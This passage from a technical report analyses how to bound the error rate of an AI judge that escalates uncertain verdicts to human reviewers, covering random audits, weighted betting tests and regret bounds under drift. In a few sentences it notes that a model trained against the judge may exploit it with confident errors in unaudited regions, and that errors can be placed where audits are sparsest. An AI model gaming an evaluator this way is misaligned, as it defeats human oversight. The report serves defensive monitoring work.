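Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a corresponding result for document review, where a filter passes some documents to human reviewers and excludes the rest. Suppose a method computes an upper bound on the share of documents that are both relevant and excluded, using only labels from reviewed documents and any amount of unlabelled data. The bound must be valid for every possible pattern of relevance, including the one in which every excluded document is relevant. The data look the same in that case, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound must be at least as large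 as the whole excluded share.

For a judge, escalated items correspond to the reviewed documents, accepted items to the excluded documents, and wrong verdicts to relevant documents. If the system accepts 80% of items, a valid upper bound cannot reliably be below 80% for overall risk or below 100% for selective risk. The initial labels allow a tighter bound only if the operator assumes they still apply.

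Some operators monitor inputs and scores instead of labels. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans with four monitors, which tracked borrower features, model scores, prediction uncertainty and confidence. When he changed the outcomes but not the borrowers' data, every monitor showed exactly zero change. This result was certain in advance, because none of the monitors uses outcomes, but it illustrates what they miss. The monitors did show a change when the borrowers' data changed too. Such a monitor could detect a new customer whose questions push more items into the middle band, but not whether the judge handles those questions badly.

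To detect the change in the middle band, the operator needs either labels on some accepted items or an assumption that links the accepted bands to something observable.

### Assumptions that link the bands

In the scenario above, the disagreement rate rises from 12% to 30% in the middle band but stays at 35% in the low band. An operator who assumed that disagreement rates in all bands always rise by the same factor would wrongly conclude that the middle band was fine. Under that assumption, the middle band's rise would come with a rise from 35% to 87.5% in the low band, which the operator would notice within a day.

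Another possible assumption is a limit on how fast the risk can rise. If selective risk grows by at most 0.1 percentage points a week, the bound of 8.7% could reach 10% after 13 weeks, when the operator needs new labels. Valdrighi and colleagues make a similar assumption for lending. For each applicant without a label, they assume a range for the probability of repayment and train the model against the worst case in that range. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that full labels would give, and this bound tightens as the ranges narrow or more applicants get labels. The quality of the result depends on the ranges, and labels alone cannot verify them for cases that are never labelled.

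The most natural reply is that risk is monotone in confidence, meaning that humans disagree with the judge less often when it is more confident. Every accepted item has higher confidence than every escalated one, so if monotonicity holds, selective risk cannot exceed the disagreement rate in any slice of escalated items. The operator can measure that rate every day.

In the running example, this gives an upper bound of 35%, which is useless for a 10% limit. Monotonicity does not rule out the change in the middle band either. After the change, the disagreement rates are 4% in the high band, 30% in the middle and 35% in the low, so they still rise as confidence falls.

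The bound is useful only if the system keeps escalating a slice of items whose disagreement rate is below 10%. Suppose the rate within the middle band rises evenly from 6% at its most confident end to 18% at the other. Only the most confident 100 of the 300 items would then have rates below 10%. The slice would have to come from those 100, so the system could accept fewer than 600 items a day instead of 800. The operator would be paying people to label items that the judge could safely have decided, in order to monitor the items it is more confident about.

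Even then, monotonicity has to hold after every future change, and labels from escalated items cannot show whether it holds among accepted ones. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a related statistic, the share of a judge's errors that occur at high confidence, for three public benchmarks. A low share is reassuring for those benchmarks but can be misleading when the stream changes. In the scenario above, the high band's share of all errors falls from 16% to 11% while selective risk nearly doubles. The paper also tests threshold selection by drawing repeatedly from one pool of benchmark items, and it does not model changes in the stream.

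Developers who use a judge as the reward in reinforcement learning have a particular reason to doubt monotonicity. Training favours answers that the judge confidently prefers, whether or not people agree. New errors are therefore likely to appear at high confidence, where the system collects no labels.

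## Random audits of accepted verdicts

An operator can get labels on accepted verdicts through random audits. For each item the threshold would accept, the system requests a human label with a known probability. In the scenario where disagreement in the middle band rises from 12% to 30%, a 5% audit rate gives 40 labels a day from the two accepted bands. Over a week, the operator should see about 38 disagreements among 280 audits, compared with about 20 if nothing had changed. The stable and changed systems now produce different data, so the impossibility argument no longer applies.

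The operator has to know how likely each accepted verdict was to get a human label. User complaints cannot replace audits, because nobody knows how likely a user is to notice a wrong verdict and report it. If reviewers skip the hardest audits, the probability of labeling is again unknown. Mixing audits into the queue of escalated items probably also helps, because reviewers then don't know when the judge was confident.

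### Inverse-propensity weighting

Let $o_t$ be 1 if a human labels item $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_t$ be the probability of a label, given the item and the past. An escalated item has $\pi_t=1$, and an item above the threshold has $\pi_t=\rho$, the audit rate. Inverse-propensity weighting replaces the loss $\ell_t$ with $o_t\ell_t/\pi_t$. At a 5% audit rate, an error found in an audit counts as 20 errors, and an unaudited verdict counts as 0.

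The weighted loss is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true loss on average over the random draws:

$$\begin{aligned}E\Big[\frac{o_t\ell_t}{\pi_t}\,\Big|\,\text{item, label, past}\Big]&=\frac{\ell_t}{\pi_t}\,P(o_t=1\mid\text{item, label, past})\\&=\frac{\ell_t}{\pi_t}\,\pi_t=\ell_t.\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because the system draws without access to the label. The proof also requires $\pi_t>0$, which audits ensure for accepted items.

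The weighted loss has variance $\ell_t^2(1/\pi_t-1)$, which grows without limit as the audit rate approaches zero. The table shows the effect for a day with 800 items above the threshold, 56 of which have wrong verdicts (a selective risk of 7%).

| Audit rate | Audits a day | Automation rate | Weight of an audited error | Standard deviation of the day's estimated selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
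| 1% | 8 | 79.2% | 100 | 9.3 points |
| 5% | 40 | 76% | 20 | 4.1 points |
| 20% | 160 | 64% | 5 | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 400 | 40% | 2 | 0.9 points |

Auditing lowers the automation rate because a human decides each audited item. At a 5% audit rate, one day's estimate often falls between 3% and 11%, and the operator needs about 16 days to reduce the standard deviation to one percentage point.

If the operator audits all accepted items at the same rate, the plain disagreement rate among the audits is about as good an estimate as the weighted one. The weights are needed when the operator varies the rate or pools audits with escalated items, which are always labeled.

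### Adaptive conformal inference with audits

Without audits, adaptive conformal inference needs a human check of every accepted verdict. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, remove this requirement. They study robots that learn from human demonstrations. The robot always asks for help when its uncertainty is high, and otherwise a person steps in only occasionally, much like escalation combined with audits. Their rule, Intermittent Quantile Tracking, divides each observed step by the probability of observing it. For an escalation threshold, the update is

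$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\gamma\,\frac{o_t}{\pi_t}(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the item is above the threshold and the human disagrees with the verdict. An escalated item lowers the threshold by $\gamma\alpha$, as before. An unaudited item above the threshold leaves it unchanged, and an audited one moves it $1/\rho$ times as far as it would with full labelling.

Escalated items always loosen the threshold, and they would have too much influence if the operator left out the weights. In the running example, with a 10% limit and 5% audits, the threshold would then settle where overall risk is about 12.2%.

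Zhao and colleagues' bound holds for any sequence of items. With a constant step size and scores between 0 and $B$, the average error rate over $T$ items is within

$$\frac{B}{\gamma T}+\frac{1}{p_{\min}T}$$

of $\alpha$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of a label at any time. The paper states this as if it held on every run. Its proof averages over the random label draws, however, so the bound applies to the expected error rate.

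For a judge, telescoping gives an upper limit on expected overall risk of

$$\alpha+\frac{1-\lambda_1+\gamma(1-\alpha)/p_{\min}}{\gamma T}.$$

With a 10% limit, $\gamma=0.01$, a starting threshold of 0.80 and 10,000 items, this bound is 10.21% with full labelling, 10.38% with 5% audits, 11.1% with 1% audits and 19.2% with 0.1% audits. The formula uses the lowest audit rate, so an operator who audits one small customer at 0.1% and everything else at 5% still gets only the 19.2% bound.

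The expected error rate is 5%, but the rate in a single run can be higher. Over 10,000 items, the random choice of audits alone produces a standard deviation of about 130 errors, or 1.3 percentage points. Each audited error also raises the threshold by 0.18, enough to move it from 0.80 to 0.98, close to full escalation. Dividing $\gamma$ by 20 would reduce this increase to 0.009, its size with full labelling, but would raise the limit after 10,000 items to 14.2%.

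Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they predicted intervals for Amazon's share price with a 90% coverage target and revealed the true price 10% of the time. With a simple forecasting model, the largest of three step sizes gave 93.7% coverage and an average interval width of 425. The middle step size gave 90.3% coverage and a width of 47, and the smallest gave 87.6% and a width of 17.

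*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) lets the operator use prior knowledge about the scores. The method uses mirror descent, which converts the threshold to a different scale, takes the weighted step there, and converts the result back. The slope of the conversion at each point is the density of scores the operator expects there, plus a constant. The threshold therefore moves in smaller steps where the operator expects more scores.

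Their bound is explicitly about the expected error rate. With non-increasing step sizes $\gamma_t$, the gap to the target is at most

$$\frac{1}{T\gamma_T}\Big(LB+\frac{L\gamma_1}{\mu\,p_{\min}}\Big),$$

where $L$ and $\mu$ bound the slope of the conversion from above and below. The lowest label probability appears here too, and also in their bound on regret. They tested the method by locating devices in three buildings from radio signals, with label probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, the lowest for the building where they expected the model to be most accurate. The error rate approached the 10% target over 2,400 items, and the total loss was lower than with the intermittent version of adaptive conformal inference.

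### Betting on audited losses

Neither of these rules tests whether the threshold in use is safe. Yu and colleagues' method, B-PAC, does this by applying a betting test to weighted losses. To apply it to a judge, one can treat their low-compute model's answer as the judge's verdict and their high-compute model's answer as the human's decision. Below, $\alpha$ is the limit on overall risk and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability.

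Each item has an uncertainty $U_t$, such as one minus the judge's confidence. The system accepts the judge's verdict if $U_t$ is below a threshold $\hat u_{t-1}$ computed from earlier items, so a higher threshold accepts more verdicts. Items at or above the threshold always get a human label, and items below it get one with audit probability $\rho_t$. Whenever there is a human label, the system uses it instead of the verdict.

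For every candidate threshold $u$ on a grid, the system then computes a weighted loss:

$$Z_t(u)=(1-\rho_{\min})\,\frac{o_t}{\pi_t}\,\ell_t\,\mathbf 1\{U_t<u\}.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the verdict is wrong, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the lowest audit probability. The factor $1-\rho_{\min}$ accounts for the errors that audits correct. The grid runs from 0, which accepts nothing, to 1 in steps of 0.001.

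Each candidate has its own e-process, which starts at 1 and follows

$$K_t(u)=K_{t-1}(u)\,\big[1+b_t(u)\,(\alpha-Z_t(u))\big],$$

where $b_t(u)$ is the bet, fixed before the item's label arrives. If the candidate's overall risk exceeds $\alpha$, the expected factor is at most 1. An item with no observed loss multiplies the money by $1+b_t\alpha$, even if nobody labelled it.

The system deploys the loosest candidate such that the money has reached $1/\delta$ for that candidate and every stricter one. This is fixed sequence testing, so the method doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among the 1,001 candidates.

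The audit rate limits the size of the bet. To keep the money from becoming negative after an audited error, the bet can be at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho_{\min})/\rho_t-\alpha}.$$

With a 10% limit and a constant audit rate of 5%, the largest bet is 0.053. Even if no loss appears, the money takes about 568 items to grow from 1 to 20. At a 20% audit rate, the largest bet is 0.256 and the same growth takes 119 items. At the largest bet, one audited error would reduce the money to zero, so certification normally takes longer.

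Yu and colleagues calculate the bet by dividing the sum of past values of $D_i=\alpha-Z_i(u)$ by one plus the sum of their squares. They replace a negative result with 0 and cap the bet at 90% of the maximum. They prove that this rule's shortfall relative to the best fixed bet in hindsight grows only logarithmically, although the proof replaces the logarithm of the money with a quadratic approximation.

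A warm-up shortens the wait by setting the audit rate to 70% for the first 200 items, after which it drops to 5%. For a 10% limit, the cap during the warm-up is about 0.72, so a stream without losses passes after about 48 items.

The wait could be shorter still, because the cap is set as though the next label might come from an audit. Until the first threshold passes, the system escalates everything, so every item is labelled with probability 1. Because the operator knows this in advance, the supermartingale argument holds for bets of up to 1.18, and at that bet 27 items without a loss are enough. It therefore makes sense for an operator who starts with full escalation to set the cap from the probabilities in force at the time.

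### The experiments with B-PAC

Yu and colleagues used two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that reasons at length (the high-compute model) and one that answers directly. On a stream made mostly of open-ended questions from the Magpie dataset, with an 8% limit and $\delta=0.1$, B-PAC sent 19% of questions to the high-compute model and used 59% of the tokens that model would have used alone. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, it sent 47% of questions to the high-compute model and used 78% of the tokens.

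Two alternatives did worse. One counted every unobserved loss as zero, the mistake that keeps loosening an escalation threshold, and it exceeded the limit. The other used the same weighted losses with Hoeffding's inequality instead of bets, which was valid but sent nearly every question to the high-compute model.

A third experiment set a 5% limit on loss and used a stream whose questions became harder. A threshold calibrated once on the easier questions exceeded the limit, while B-PAC stayed below it. This is weaker evidence about drift than it seems, because the experiment measured average loss since the start. The early, easy questions keep that average low for some time after the current risk has risen above 5%.

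In further tests, the system was slow to loosen the threshold when the audit rate was fixed at 5%, and it wasted computation when the rate was fixed at 70%. Warm-up length mattered little within a wide middle range, but a warm-up of 10 items was too short.

### Stable and drifting streams

As in the earlier methods, loosening the threshold cannot lower overall risk, and a threshold can pass only after all stricter ones have passed. B-PAC therefore cannot deploy any unsafe threshold until the money for $u^*$, the strictest unsafe threshold on the grid, reaches $1/\delta$.

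On a stable stream, the threshold $u^*$ does not change. Its e-process never increases in expectation, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. This gives an anytime-valid guarantee on overall risk.

Under drift, looser thresholds still have at least as much overall risk at any given moment, the audit probabilities are still known, and each bet still precedes its label. But $u^*$ can change. A threshold that is unsafe today may have been safe for months, with its money coming from bets that were favourable at the time. Ville's inequality doesn't limit how much money it has when it becomes unsafe.

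For example, suppose the high and middle bands together have an overall risk of 5.6% and the operator audits 5% of accepted items. With the best fixed bet, the logarithm of the money grows by about 0.0007 per item and reaches 21 after 30 days. Disagreement in the middle band then rises to 30%, which raises overall risk after audits to 10.45%, just above the limit. With the same bet, the money itself takes roughly 18 days to fall below 20, and the system keeps using the unsafe threshold until then.

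Yu and colleagues have a separate theorem for streams that change arbitrarily. It uses a different selection rule, in which each candidate gets a share $\nu(u)$ of the failure probability and passes when its money reaches $1/(\delta\nu(u))$. With 1,001 equal shares and $\delta=0.05$, the money has to reach about 20,000 instead of 20. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the deployed threshold then satisfies the following at all times:

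$$\sum_{j=1}^{t}\frac{b_j(\hat u_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} b_i(\hat u_t)}\;r_j(\hat u_t)\le\alpha .$$

$r_j(u)$ is the overall risk that threshold $u$ would have had at item $j$, given the past. The theorem limits a weighted average of past risks, not the current risk. With equal bets, a threshold that had no risk for 10,000 items and 50% risk afterwards would still satisfy the inequality for another 2,500 items. Under the paper's betting rule, bets shrink after losses, so high-risk periods may receive even less weight.

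For practical use, Yu and colleagues recommend the original selection rule on changing streams too, because it saves more computation and worked in their tests. Neither theorem covers this combination.

### Humans as the reference

B-PAC measures how often the low-compute model does worse than the high-compute one. Yu and colleagues kept only questions that the high-compute model answered correctly or, for open-ended questions, better than the low-compute model. An operator of an AI judge cannot filter the stream in this way, but the judge's guarantee uses the human label as its standard, so the operator does not have to account for a separate gap between the reference and the truth.

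Human labels are also noisier. Yu and colleagues point out that their guarantee still holds for random losses if it applies to the loss averaged over the randomness. For a judge, the guarantee would limit how often it disagrees with a reviewer drawn at random from the usual pool. In the annotation study by Jung and colleagues, nearly 10% of annotators disagreed with the majority even on items that the judges decided, so a judge that always matched the majority would still come close to a 10% limit. The operator could have several people label each audit and use the majority label, but each audit would cost several times as much.

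The guarantee also concerns overall risk, so selective risk can exceed the limit. In the running example, with a 10% limit and 5% audits, B-PAC could eventually accept the high and middle bands and 70% of the low band, and selective risk would be 11.2%.

### Choosing which verdicts to audit

Yu and colleagues audit all items below the uncertainty threshold at the same rate. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) lets the label probability depend on the item. The operator sets a budget, such as labels for 30% of items, and uses past data to choose a probability $q_t(x)$ for each kind of item. Dividing each observed loss by $q_t(x)$ keeps the betting test valid on a stable stream for any probabilities above a positive minimum.

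Xu and colleagues choose audit probabilities by maximising a lower bound on the growth of the money. The best audit probability for each kind of item is proportional to the standard deviation of its loss. If humans disagree with a verdict with probability $p$, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is 0.20 for the high band and 0.32 for the middle band. With 40 audits a day, the operator should therefore audit about 4.0% of the high band and 6.6% of the middle band, or 20 items from each.

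They also use model predictions to save labels. If $\hat r_t$ is the predicted loss for an item, the test uses

$$\hat r_t+\frac{o_t}{q_t}(\ell_t-\hat r_t)$$

in place of the weighted loss. On average over the draws, the second term equals $\ell_t-\hat r_t$, so the sum equals $\ell_t$ however poor the prediction. A good prediction leaves only a small remainder to estimate from labels, while a bad one increases the variance. The best prediction is the true expected loss for that kind of item.

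In the running example, predicting the exact disagreement rate of each band would reduce the audits needed for a given precision by about 9%, and also choosing the best audit rates would bring the total reduction to about 15%. These reductions are modest because accepted verdicts are rarely wrong, so a prediction removes little of the uncertainty. A confidence score that better separated risky verdicts from safe ones would allow larger reductions.

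Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and ImageNet images, with a 10% limit on risk and a 5% failure probability. After the same number of labels, their policies came closer to the best safe threshold than labelling everything or sampling at random did, and the share of unsafe runs stayed below 5%. The simulation suits the method well because each item's score is its exact outcome probability.

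An audit policy based on uncertainty is weak where the judge is most confident, because those verdicts get the fewest labels and new errors may appear among them if another model learns to exploit the judge. *Pro-Active Inference*, which selects items from a fixed pool for labelling, combines uncertainty-based sampling with uniform sampling so that every item has a positive probability of being selected.

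For a judge, that floor should be well above zero. At a floor of 1%, the largest permitted bet at a 10% limit is about 0.01, and certification takes at least about 3,000 items even if no loss appears. The saving of 15% does not seem worth a much lower floor.

### A test for selective risk

Audits also let an operator test selective risk, which they usually want to limit. We derived the following test for this report from the weighting and betting arguments above.

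Let $a_t(u)$ be 1 if candidate threshold $u$ would accept item $t$, and let $w_t$ be 1 if the human disagrees with the verdict. If $r_t(u)$ is the candidate's selective risk given the past, then

$$E[a_t(u)(w_t-\alpha)\mid\text{past}]=P(a_t(u)=1\mid\text{past})\,\big(r_t(u)-\alpha\big).$$

The left side is at least zero whenever the selective risk is at least $\alpha$. Weighting the whole expression gives

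$$G_t(u)=\frac{o_t}{\pi_t}\,a_t(u)\,(w_t-\alpha),\qquad K_t(u)=K_{t-1}(u)\,\big(1-b_t(u)\,G_t(u)\big).$$

The weight doesn't change the expected value, so if the threshold is unsafe, each factor has an expected value of at most 1. The money cannot become negative if each bet is between 0 and $\pi_{\min}/(1-\alpha)$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the lowest label probability. By Ville's inequality, the money for a threshold that is always unsafe reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$.

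Unlike B-PAC, this test has no factor of $1-\rho$. Audits at a constant rate remove the same share of right and wrong verdicts from the accepted set, so selective risk stays the same.

For the threshold in use, an audited verdict multiplies the money by $1-(b/\rho)(w-\alpha)$, and an unaudited one leaves it unchanged. This is the ordinary betting test on audited items alone, with a bet of $b/\rho$. At the best bet, it still needs about 118 labels for the high band and 542 for the high and middle bands together. Collecting 542 labels takes 68 days at a 1% audit rate, 14 days at 5% and 3.4 days at 20%, compared with less than a day under full escalation.

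The operator could also weight only the loss, using $a_t(u)(o_tw_t/\pi_t-\alpha)$, because determining which items each candidate would accept doesn't require a label. At a 5% audit rate, this would need slightly more audits, about 128 for the high band and 593 for both bands.

Audits also help an operator who has automated too early. Suppose the system already accepts the high band, audits 5% of it, and escalates the other bands. To test whether the system can also accept the middle band, the operator combines the 300 middle-band labels a day, each with weight 1, with 25 high-band audits a day, each with weight 20. With the best bet, the two bands together pass the test after about a week.

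On a stable stream, fixed sequence testing again lets the operator test several thresholds without dividing $\delta$ among them. But a very strict threshold accepts few items, so it gets few audits, and no looser threshold can be tested until it passes. B-PAC's grid of 1,001 values would therefore be a poor choice here. A short list starting with a threshold that accepts a substantial share of items should work much better.

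## What can be guaranteed on a stream that may change arbitrarily

The betting tests on audited verdicts work as long as an unsafe threshold stays unsafe. If disagreement rates can change arbitrarily, old evidence about a threshold may be worthless, and no method can guarantee that the next accepted verdict is safe. Guarantees are still possible for totals over the whole stream, and their strength depends on which items get labels and what those labels cost.

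### Regret and hidden outcomes

Researchers call a stream adversarial when they assume nothing about how its items and labels arise. A guarantee must then hold even if an opponent picks every item to make the system fail. An oblivious opponent fixes the whole stream in advance, while an adaptive one can react to the system's earlier decisions, much as a model does when it trains on a judge's verdicts.

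Since an opponent can make every threshold perform badly, the usual yardstick is relative. Regret is the system's total cost minus the cost of the best single threshold, chosen in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u_t)-\min_u\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u).$$

Here $u_t$ is the threshold the system uses on item $t$, and $\ell_t(u)$ is the cost of using threshold $u$ on that item. Suppose an accepted error costs 1 and an escalation costs 0.1. Over 10,000 items of the running example, escalating everything costs 1,000, accepting only the high band costs 700, accepting the high and middle bands costs 760, and accepting everything costs 1,260. The best fixed threshold therefore costs 700, so a system with a total cost of 800 has a regret of 100.

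If the system accepts a verdict that nobody checks, it doesn't observe the resulting loss. Partial monitoring games cover such cases, because each action produces an observation that may reveal nothing about the action's outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem by Lattimore and Szepesvári about games with finitely many actions and outcomes. In these games, the best achievable worst-case regret over $T$ rounds either stays bounded or grows like $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$.

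A rough calculation explains the two middle rates. Labels on $n$ random items are enough to estimate each threshold's average cost to within about $1/\sqrt n$, and an error of that size adds about $T/\sqrt n$ to the regret over a stream of $T$ items. If every item gets a free label, then $n=T$ and the regret is about $\sqrt T$. If each label costs one unit, the regret including label costs is about $n+T/\sqrt n$, which is smallest when $n$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million items, ignoring constants, regret is about 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

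| Items with labels | Typical source | Growth of worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| All | An automatic verifier | $\sqrt T$ |
| Accepted only | Users who rate the answers they receive | $\sqrt T$ |
| Escalated only | Reviewers who decide what the judge does not | $\sqrt T$ or $T^{2/3}$, depending on the cost of an extra escalation |

The last row assumes that the system also escalates some items at random.

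### Errors against extra escalations

Gangrade and colleagues study a learner that sees labels only when it escalates. They count its errors and escalations separately, and compare it with the rule that escalates least among those that make no errors.

Their algorithm starts with the full list of escalation thresholds. If all remaining thresholds would escalate an item, the system escalates it. Otherwise, the system escalates the item with a small probability $p$ and accepts the judge's verdict the rest of the time. Whenever a human disagrees with the verdict on an escalated item, the system permanently discards every threshold that would have accepted that verdict.

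The random escalations add about $pT$ to the total. Each error that the loosest remaining threshold would make is caught with probability $p$, so on average slightly fewer than $1/p$ errors get through before the system discards that threshold. Setting $p=T^{-\mu}$ gives about $T^{\mu}$ errors and $T^{1-\mu}$ extra escalations. With $\mu=1/2$ and $T=10{,}000$ items, $p$ is 1%, and both numbers are about 100, ignoring constants.

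With three rules on the list and a 5% failure probability, the constants in the published theorem make its error bound about 12,900, which is more than the number of items. For thresholds, counting errors directly gives a much better bound of at most 99 expected errors per discarded threshold. Both bounds hold against an adaptive opponent.

No algorithm can improve the trade-off between errors and unnecessary escalations by more than a constant factor. Consider two streams of 10,000 similar items. The judge is always right on the first, so every escalation is unnecessary. It is wrong 1% of the time on the second, so the only error-free rule escalates everything. A learner that escalates 100 items has about a 37% chance of seeing no error on the second stream. It then has no reason to stop accepting the judge's answers, and it makes about 100 errors. Gangrade and colleagues' lower bound implies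 that any learner that averages 100 unnecessary escalations on the first stream makes at least 12 expected errors on the second. More generally, the product of errors and extra escalations must be at least of order $T$.

The problem is easier when the comparison rule makes no errors, because a single observed error is enough to discard a threshold. After $n$ labels without an error, a threshold's error rate is probably below about $1/n$, so the total loss is of order $n+T/n$ instead of $n+T/\sqrt n$. Distinguishing an error rate of 9% from one of 11% takes far more labels than distinguishing 0% from 2%.

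This advantage is of little use to an operator who tolerates 10% errors. In the running example, the high band produces 20 errors a day, and 1% random escalations reveal one of them every five days on average. A single observed error rules out every threshold that accepts anything, so the system escalates everything from then on. This is a success by the theorem's standard, because the only error-free rule in the example also escalates everything.

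Gangrade and colleagues faced the same problem in their experiments on images and gas-sensor data, where none of their 600 rules was error-free. They therefore discarded a rule only when its observed errors exceeded a tolerated share plus an allowance for noise. The modified method abstained about as often as the best rule, or less often, and made few additional errors. They did not extend the theory to this version.

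### Random queries in place of decisions

Skalse and colleagues allow for errors in the comparison rule. In their method, Online Conformal Prediction with Queries (OCPQ), the system either outputs a prediction set for an item or requests its label, never both, so it can never check a set it outputs against the true label.

For a threshold $m$ between 0 and 1, the set contains every answer whose probability is within $m$ of the most likely answer's. At $m=0$ the set normally has one answer, and at $m=1$ it has all of them. The threshold's reward is $1-m(1-\beta)$ if the set contains the true answer, where $\beta$ is the coverage level the operator wants. The reward is 0 for a set that misses the true answer and for a query.

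OCPQ queries each item with probability $\varepsilon$. A label shows what every threshold would have earned, including those the system was unlikely to choose. The estimated reward for threshold $m$ is

$$\hat X_{m,t}=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{1-R(m,t)}{\varepsilon}&\text{after a query,}\\[4pt]1&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R(m,t)$ is the true reward. This is inverse-propensity weighting applied to the shortfall $1-R$, and its expected value is

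$$(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon-(1-R(m,t))=R(m,t).$$

When it does not query, the system draws threshold $m$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\hat Z_m}$, where $\hat Z_m$ is the sum of past estimates for $m$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This scheme, known as exponential weights, draws thresholds with higher estimated reward more often.

For $|M|$ candidate thresholds, expected regret is at most

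$$\frac{\ln|M|}{\eta}+\varepsilon T+\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}T .$$

The first term is the loss from starting without knowing which threshold is best, the second is the reward lost to queries, and the third comes from noise in the estimates. Choosing $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$ and $\eta=T^{-2/3}\sqrt{\ln|M|}$ gives a bound of $T^{2/3}(2\sqrt{\ln|M|}+1)$.

Low regret implies coverage for a simple reason. The threshold $m=1$ always includes the true answer, so it earns $\beta$ on every item. The best threshold earns at least as much, and the system falls short of that by at most its regret. Since the system earns at most 1 per item, and only when its set contains the answer,

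$$E[\text{coverage}]\ge\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln|M|}+1}{T^{1/3}} .$$

Queries count as misses here. With six thresholds, the bound is 37 percentage points below $\beta$ after 1,000 items, with queries on 10% of them, and 3.7 points below $\beta$ after a million items, with queries on 1%. Skalse and colleagues also bound the coverage of a single run. With 95% probability, that coverage is at most about 12 points below $\beta$ after a million items, but the bound is vacuous at 1,000 items.

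These results require an oblivious opponent and labels that arrive before the next item. The system can handle a delay of up to $n$ items by running $n$ interleaved copies, but this multiplies the regret bound by $n^{1/3}$. At 1,000 items a day, a one-day delay makes the bound ten times as large.

### Why choosing the queries does not help

Querying only items that look difficult, in order to save labels, makes the noise term in the regret bound larger than if the same query budget were spread evenly. When the query probability $q_t$ varies, this term contains the sum of $1/q_t$, which for a fixed budget is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. For example, two items with probabilities of 10% add a total of 20 to the sum, while two items with probabilities of 5% and 15% add 26.7.

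Skalse and colleagues conclude that adaptive querying cannot beat a fixed rate in the worst case, but their calculation shows only that a fixed rate has the best *upper bound*. More convincingly, they also show that no strategy in this game can have worst-case regret that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$, so adaptive querying can improve the constant at most. Intuitively, an opponent who knows the method can put the errors on the items it queries least.

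The constant can improve. In simulations, Exploration by Optimisation, a general partial-monitoring algorithm that adapts its queries, had consistently lower regret than OCPQ. But it has to solve an optimisation problem for every item, and its query rate is hard to predict.

### Experiments with OCPQ

Skalse and colleagues trained image classifiers on standard datasets and tested them on different or corrupted images. Coverage stayed above both the theoretical bound and the classifier's own accuracy. When a stream switched from clean to corrupted images after 10,000 items, coverage fell but soon recovered. Coverage was often well above $\beta$, so the sets were larger than necessary. A second version, which estimates past coverage from the queries and adjusts $\beta$ at intervals, came closer to the target.

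They also tested a classifier that sorts language-model prompts by type of risk. It was trained only on ordinary prompts and was less accurate on adversarially reworded ones. With $\beta=75\%$ and 64 thresholds, coverage on the reworded prompts was about 72%, while the bound was only 48%. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller sets at the same coverage, but the difference was modest given that OCPQ received only about 5% of the labels. Each run shuffled one fixed collection of prompts, so this experiment tests a mismatch with the training data, not a stream that keeps changing.

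### From prediction sets to escalation

As before, the judge's verdict is accepted when the set contains one answer and escalated when it contains two. The set excludes the second answer when the judge's confidence is above $(1+m)/2$, so $m=0.5$ corresponds to an escalation threshold of 0.75.

The coverage guarantee then limits overall risk. With $\beta=90\%$, six thresholds and a million items, expected overall risk is at most about 12.7%. The guarantee does not limit selective risk, because two-answer sets count as successes however bad the accepted verdicts are. Skalse and colleagues say they also control "selective coverage", but they mean coverage among all sets the system outputs, including those with both answers.

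The guarantee does not ensure useful automation either. Suppose the high band starts at a confidence of 0.9. Accepting only this band, with $m=0.8$, earns an average reward of $0.92\times0.98=0.9016$, while escalating everything earns 0.9. The difference is so small that it would take about 12 billion items for the regret bound to rule out a system that always escalates.

A better reward for a judge is 1 for a correct accepted verdict, 0.9 for an escalation and 0 for an accepted error. The theorems still hold with this reward. Accepting the high band now gives an average reward of 0.93, and the regret bound rules out constant escalation only after about 1.8 million items, which is still about five years at 1,000 items a day.

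### Feedback on accepted answers

Lee and colleagues get the faster $\sqrt T$ rate using feedback only on accepted answers. Their method, ExAUL, also draws its threshold at random using exponential weights. An ordinary bandit algorithm, which learns only about the option it chose, would have a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T|M|\ln|M|}$, where $|M|$ is the number of options.

ExAUL avoids this because it uses feedback on an accepted answer to update every threshold that would have accepted it. When the system abstains, ExAUL can also compute the loss for every other threshold that would have abstained, because the loss for abstaining is fixed. This removes the factor $\sqrt{|M|}$, which is about 32 for the paper's grid of 1,000 thresholds. The resulting order, $\sqrt{T\ln|M|}$, is the same as with full feedback.

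Their conversion from regret to selective risk is easiest to see if an accepted error costs 1 and an escalation costs $\alpha$, the limit on selective risk. The threshold that escalates everything costs $\alpha T$. The best threshold costs no more than that, so with $N_T$ accepted verdicts,

$$\text{accepted errors}+\alpha(T-N_T)\le\alpha T+\mathrm{Reg}_T ,$$

and therefore

$$\text{accepted errors}\le\alpha N_T+\mathrm{Reg}_T .$$

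Dividing by $N_T$ shows that selective risk exceeds $\alpha$ by at most $\mathrm{Reg}_T/N_T$. Lee and colleagues add a small penalty for abstaining, which encourages the system to answer and adds at most about $\sqrt T$ to the permitted errors. This gives a long-run guarantee on selective risk that holds with high probability, even against an adaptive opponent.

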